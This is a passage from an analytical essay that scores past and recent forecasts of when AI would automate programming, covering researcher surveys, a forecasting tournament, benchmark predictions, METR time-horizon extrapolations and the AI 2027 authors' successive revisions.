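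Retelling adds to the problem by making predictions bolder. Computing's *AI will replace coders by 2040, warn academics* reported that the Oak Ridge researchers were certain of a shift from human coders to AI, and that by 2040 machines would write code better and faster than the best human coders. Scoring the headline instead of the paper would change the forecast from "most new code" to the whole occupation, and its lenient ratio from 0.36 to an open "at least 0.41".

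The surveys also have a selection problem, because someone chose the questions. Researchers answered questions about quicksort and hacking contests, while analysts wrote about projects and products, and nobody asked the two groups about the same event. Levermore wanted pundits, technical experts and professional forecasters to answer the same questions to allow a fair comparison. The closest example for automated programming before 2021 is a pair of similar questions that Metaculus users and the 2019 respondents answered within a few months of each other.

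### Judging with hindsight

Vague wording gives later judges a lot of freedom. Muehlhauser's example is a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made it true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

The lenient and strict dates for code leave similar room for judgment, because people chose both after seeing what the machines could do. The lenient date for "most new code" comes from Google, which publishes its figures, and another company would give a different date. According to Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Making Coders Obsolete?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the share of AI-written code in its repositories at 20% to 30% in April 2025. A year later, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that the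 vast majority of people he met at leading AI laboratories and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI systems. A difference of one year hardly matters for the Oak Ridge forecast, because it changes a 22-year forecast's ratio by only 0.05.

Rulings by people who weren't comparing groups of forecasters give some protection against hindsight. Metaculus resolved its question to the date of the Codex paper, and after Copilot appeared, Forrester's analyst conceded that he had been too cautious. But Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the 2019 version of the Python question, did not list its milestone among those met by January 2022, six months after Codex.

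The result for the 2016 Python forecast depends heavily on who judges whether Codex counts. If it doesn't, and no laboratory could build a qualifying system by December 2026, the ratio rises from 0.51 to at least 1.05, and the forecast was at least slightly too early instead of five years too late.

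## Do later forecasts show the same pattern?

Most of the errors in forecasts from 2015 to 2020 came from failing to foresee that a language model trained on public code would learn to program. People who made forecasts after 2021 already knew this had happened, so their predictions are a partly separate test of whether forecasters expect progress in code too late, whether company leaders expect it too early, and whether specialists do better than careful amateurs.

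### Superforecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-controlled comparison, a tournament held between June and October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The institute rewarded participants for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute highlighted four AI results, none of which was about writing code. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each result, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

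| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

We can check these forecasts by reading each number as the probability forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the one that occurred. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities should average 50%, because results should land above her median as often as below it. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated group would average 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25. The numbers shouldn't be turned into Brier scores, because the outcomes set the thresholds.

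The true odds are less extreme, because one advance in language models can raise all four results and because the tournament also had other AI questions. Even so, both groups clearly underestimated the results, and the superforecasters were further off.

The specialists' better AI forecasts don't make them better forecasters in general. Across all the resolved questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On climate, specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Specialists also overestimated carbon capture by more than superforecasters did. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on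 AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge of it.

Individual participants in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Still, trend extrapolation did well in a kind of comparison that nobody made for automated programming before 2021.

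The institute later set up LEAP, a panel of experts who repeatedly answer questions about AI. Its forecasts mostly concern 2030, so they can't be scored yet. One question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of "rapid" AI progress best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the scenario's probability. But an expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

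### New coding tasks in the 2023 survey

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, almost four times as many as in 2022. They asked about 32 tasks from earlier surveys and seven new ones. Four of the new tasks involve code: building a payment-processing site from scratch, fine-tuning an open-source language model (training it further for a particular purpose), finding and patching a security flaw, and replicating a machine-learning paper. As in 2016, respondents estimated when each task would be feasible for a top laboratory.

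The combined forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build the payment site by 2028, and the same for fine-tuning. For the other two tasks, it reached 50% by about the mid-2030s.

| Task | Best evidence by December 2026 | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a security flaw | Systems in DARPA's contest found and repaired real flaws by August 2025 | Yes |
| Fine-tune a language model | AI beat the human baseline on a set of research tasks that includes fine-tuning GPT-2, by the end of 2025 | Very probably |
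| Build a payment site | AI often completes very large software tasks when the result is easy to check | Probably |
| Replicate a paper | AI does well on short, tidy research problems | Unclear |

The evidence supports only a "probably" for the payment site. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's tasks is estimated at roughly 12 hours, so its horizon on the easily checked tasks would be about 240 hours, or six working weeks, which should be enough for a basic site. But a site that handles money also has to be secure, and passing tests doesn't prove that it is. The article's author, who follows the field closely, had expected the horizon on easily checked tasks to be only about four times as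 long, and so had greatly underestimated this ability.

The form of the question mattered as much as it had in 2016. Asked when machines would outperform people at every task, researchers who named years put a 50% chance on it happening within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities put the same chance at 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast from the previous year's survey. A larger sample makes the average of these opinions more precise, but it doesn't make them more settled.

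### Ten thousand lines without a bug

Sceptics also made testable forecasts. In 2022 Gary Marcus, who had argued in *Rebooting AI* for an approach other than deep learning, predicted that AI would still be unable to do several things in 2029. One was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert user. Combining existing libraries would not count as writing the code.

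The same task later appeared in a list Marcus made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. In 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of its tasks by the end of the year. The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year, judged him right. But a reader replied that Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, could probably manage the 10,000 lines, which is not a lot of code in some programming languages.

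Whether Marcus turns out to be right about 2029 depends mostly on "bug-free". If a programmer makes one mistake per thousand lines, and mistakes are independent, the chance that 10,000 lines contain none is

(1 − 1/1000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 20,000. Even an even chance of perfection requires fewer than one mistake per 14,000 lines. Human programmers would fail this test too. If "bug-free" only means that the program passes a thorough set of tests, AI could probably do it by 2026, and Marcus's forecast was too pessimistic by at least three years. On the literal reading, he may well be right in 2029, but that would say little about whether AI can do a programmer's work.

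### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast in the other direction. In March 2025 he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code".

jessicata judged this false "in the relevant sense", and readers then argued about what that sense was. Counting every line generated anywhere would be meaningless, since a simple script can print millions of them. One reader thought Amodei meant economically useful code, because he had been talking about jobs. Another pointed to an evaluation that found the claim untrue even of Anthropic's own code. A third replied that Anthropic might be the wrong place to look, because AI should write the largest share at companies that do routine work.

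The forecast was wrong on every one of these readings that has figures. AI was writing about half of Google's new code when the six months ended, and surveys suggest that it still wrote less than half of code across the industry in 2026. Anthropic reported in June 2026, nine months after Amodei's deadline, that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged code. If Amodei meant Anthropic, his forecast was about a year too early, which is small compared with the five-year error in researchers' 2016 forecast for simple Python code.

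Like Gartner and Cuban, Amodei expected adoption too soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave his company's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true. Most of the 2025 predictions that jessicata graded also overestimated AI, though she notes that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from it.

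### Benchmark scores a year ahead

Surveys that ask everyone for a number avoid much of this selection. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict several results for the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. They were an unusual group, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less.

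Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column of the table is the actual gain over the year divided by the predicted gain, so a number above 1 means progress was faster than predicted.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real code) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
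| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

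OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Measured from these scores, the gain on SWE-bench Verified was only 0.56 times the predicted gain, but the ratio for FrontierMath hardly changes.

People had sensible reasons to expect 88% on SWE-bench Verified. Labs were working hard on that benchmark, its tasks suited reasoning models, and scores on other benchmarks had usually climbed quickly once they reached this range. Anthropic reported 93.9% in April 2026, so the forecast was at most about four months early.

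Based on the reasons forecasters gave for their Cybench predictions, Epoch AI thinks they made two mistakes. Some ignored the existing trend and relied on a feeling that the tasks were hard. Others expected laboratories to withhold good scores because skill at hacking would invite scrutiny.

The forecasts for the five benchmarks were much more accurate than those for revenue and public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. Many respondents had also assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the true rate at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

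So forecasts made one year ahead were more accurate for benchmark scores than for use and public reaction. Only two measures covered use and public reaction, but Amodei's forecast fits the same pattern. Forecasters underestimated how much people would pay for AI, while Amodei overestimated how much code it would write. Benchmarks have a past trend and a fixed definition, whereas adoption also depends on prices, habits and trust.

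Some earlier benchmark forecasts were less accurate. The AI forecaster Eli Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, and participants in that year's tournament underestimated progress on both benchmarks again. AI Digest's readers may have done better because they looked only a year ahead or were more optimistic about AI, or because forecasters had learned from these mistakes. The two exercises differ in all three ways, so comparing them can't show which mattered most.

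Short-term accuracy also gives little evidence about whose long-term forecasts are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on its resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

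Before 2021, nobody had turned a measured trend into a date for automated programming. METR's time horizon made this easy. In one of the 2025 forecasts that jessicata collected, AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 probably did so in February 2026, a few months earlier than he predicted.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected the horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. It has since doubled faster, about every four months. Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. Two working weeks, or 80 hours in total, is about 1.6 doublings from there, so models would reach it in mid-2027 if the recent pace continues.

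Both forecasts look accurate, and if they were wrong, they were slightly too late. The trend sped up after they were made, which could not have been predicted by extending the earlier trend. Both were forecasts of METR's time horizon measure rather than of when AI would automate programming jobs, and nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a team of programmers.

### The AI 2027 authors change their minds

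The AI Futures Project has tried to answer that question more thoroughly than anyone else, and has published its revisions. In April 2025, its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which an AI company automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had graded the 2016 survey, is a co-author.

Many newspapers reported 2027 as the AI 2027 authors' prediction, but it was only the single year they considered most likely. If someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, the most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the authors kept the story in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.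 Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030.

The group later switched to a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is close to automating the whole occupation, but only within one company.

| Revision | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
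|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | A corrected model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on speed-up and revenue |
| November 2026 | By the end of 2027 (implied) | By the end of 2027 (implied) | METR's report on Anthropic |

The delay in December 2025 came mostly from fixing the model rather than from disappointing news about AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), run with Lifland's estimates, put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model had. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding. The old model had left out how research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and it contained a programming error. Slower growth in computing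 power and staff added about a year, counting the computing power needed for experiments added another, and updated estimates, mostly of time horizons, added the fifth.

Lifland had suspected mistakes of this kind. The old model's median was December 2028, but he had publicly forecast 2030 to allow for anything the model had left out.

The dates then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one. The forecasts are sensitive to such judgements. Changing only the doubling time, from 4 months to 4.5, moves Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028.

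By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them *U* times as fast today, an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of *U*\*, and the quantity *U* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*t* = *d* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. With these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which is May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it allows progress to accelerate.

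The forecast's weak point is its estimate of today's speed-up from AI. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at a factor of 4, but METR's trials found between 1.04 and 1.2 and probably missed some of the benefit. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by a year, to May 2029. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that three methods, based on time horizons, speed-up and revenue, gave similar dates. This agreement is reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods.

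The November revision was the most abrupt. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone accounted for a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. All the authors now expected an AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. In their model such an AI comes after the Automated Coder, so their date for automated coding can be no later.

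Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly. He suspects that more computing power for experiments explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. This affects the forecast for coding, because AI coders would then account for less of the acceleration. He also argues that automating AI research doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect, but this objection hardly affects the coding forecast.

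None of these forecasts can be scored yet. In August, the earliest date to which any of the three authors gave even a 10% chance was January 2027. The authors wrote in the same update that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments or companies deliberately slow down, a late Automated Coder won't prove the forecast wrong.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's intermediate predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by August they had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where they had predicted 85% by mid-2025 but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

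An average of such different measures can hide the most important one. Second Thoughts, a blog, pointed out that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that benchmarks and data-centre construction had raised the average to 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the speed-up fell short partly because they overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

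### Too late over years, too early over months

Five of the later forecasts about code allow at least a rough timing ratio.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted for | Outcome | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey: fine-tune a language model | October 2023 | 2028 | Very probably by the end of 2025 | About 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 2023 survey: build a payment site | October 2023 | 2028 | Probably by mid-2026 | About 0.5 to 0.65 |
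| AI Digest survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified | Around January 2025 | December 2025 | By April 2026 | About 1 to 1.3 |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | Between January and April 2026 | About 2 to 4 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Not across the industry by December 2026 | At least 3.5 |

The 2023 forecasts were too late and the 2025 forecasts were too early. The table would probably show this pattern even if people hadn't overcorrected after ChatGPT. As with the earlier forecasts, those that aren't due yet have a final score only if the event came early. Also, an event predicted six months ahead can come at most six months early, but it can come years late. *AI 2027* was off by less than a year on SWE-bench Verified, while the survey's date for fine-tuning was off by at least two years.

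The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey don't have this problem, because they compared forecasts with results on dates fixed in advance. In the tournament, both groups badly underestimated AI progress over about three years. In the AI Digest survey, which looked one year ahead, four of the five benchmark scores beat the median forecast, two of them only slightly, and the score on the one test of ordinary programming fell below it. Forecasters therefore still tend to predict that advances will come too late when they look several years ahead, but this tendency is much weaker, and perhaps absent for code, over a single year.
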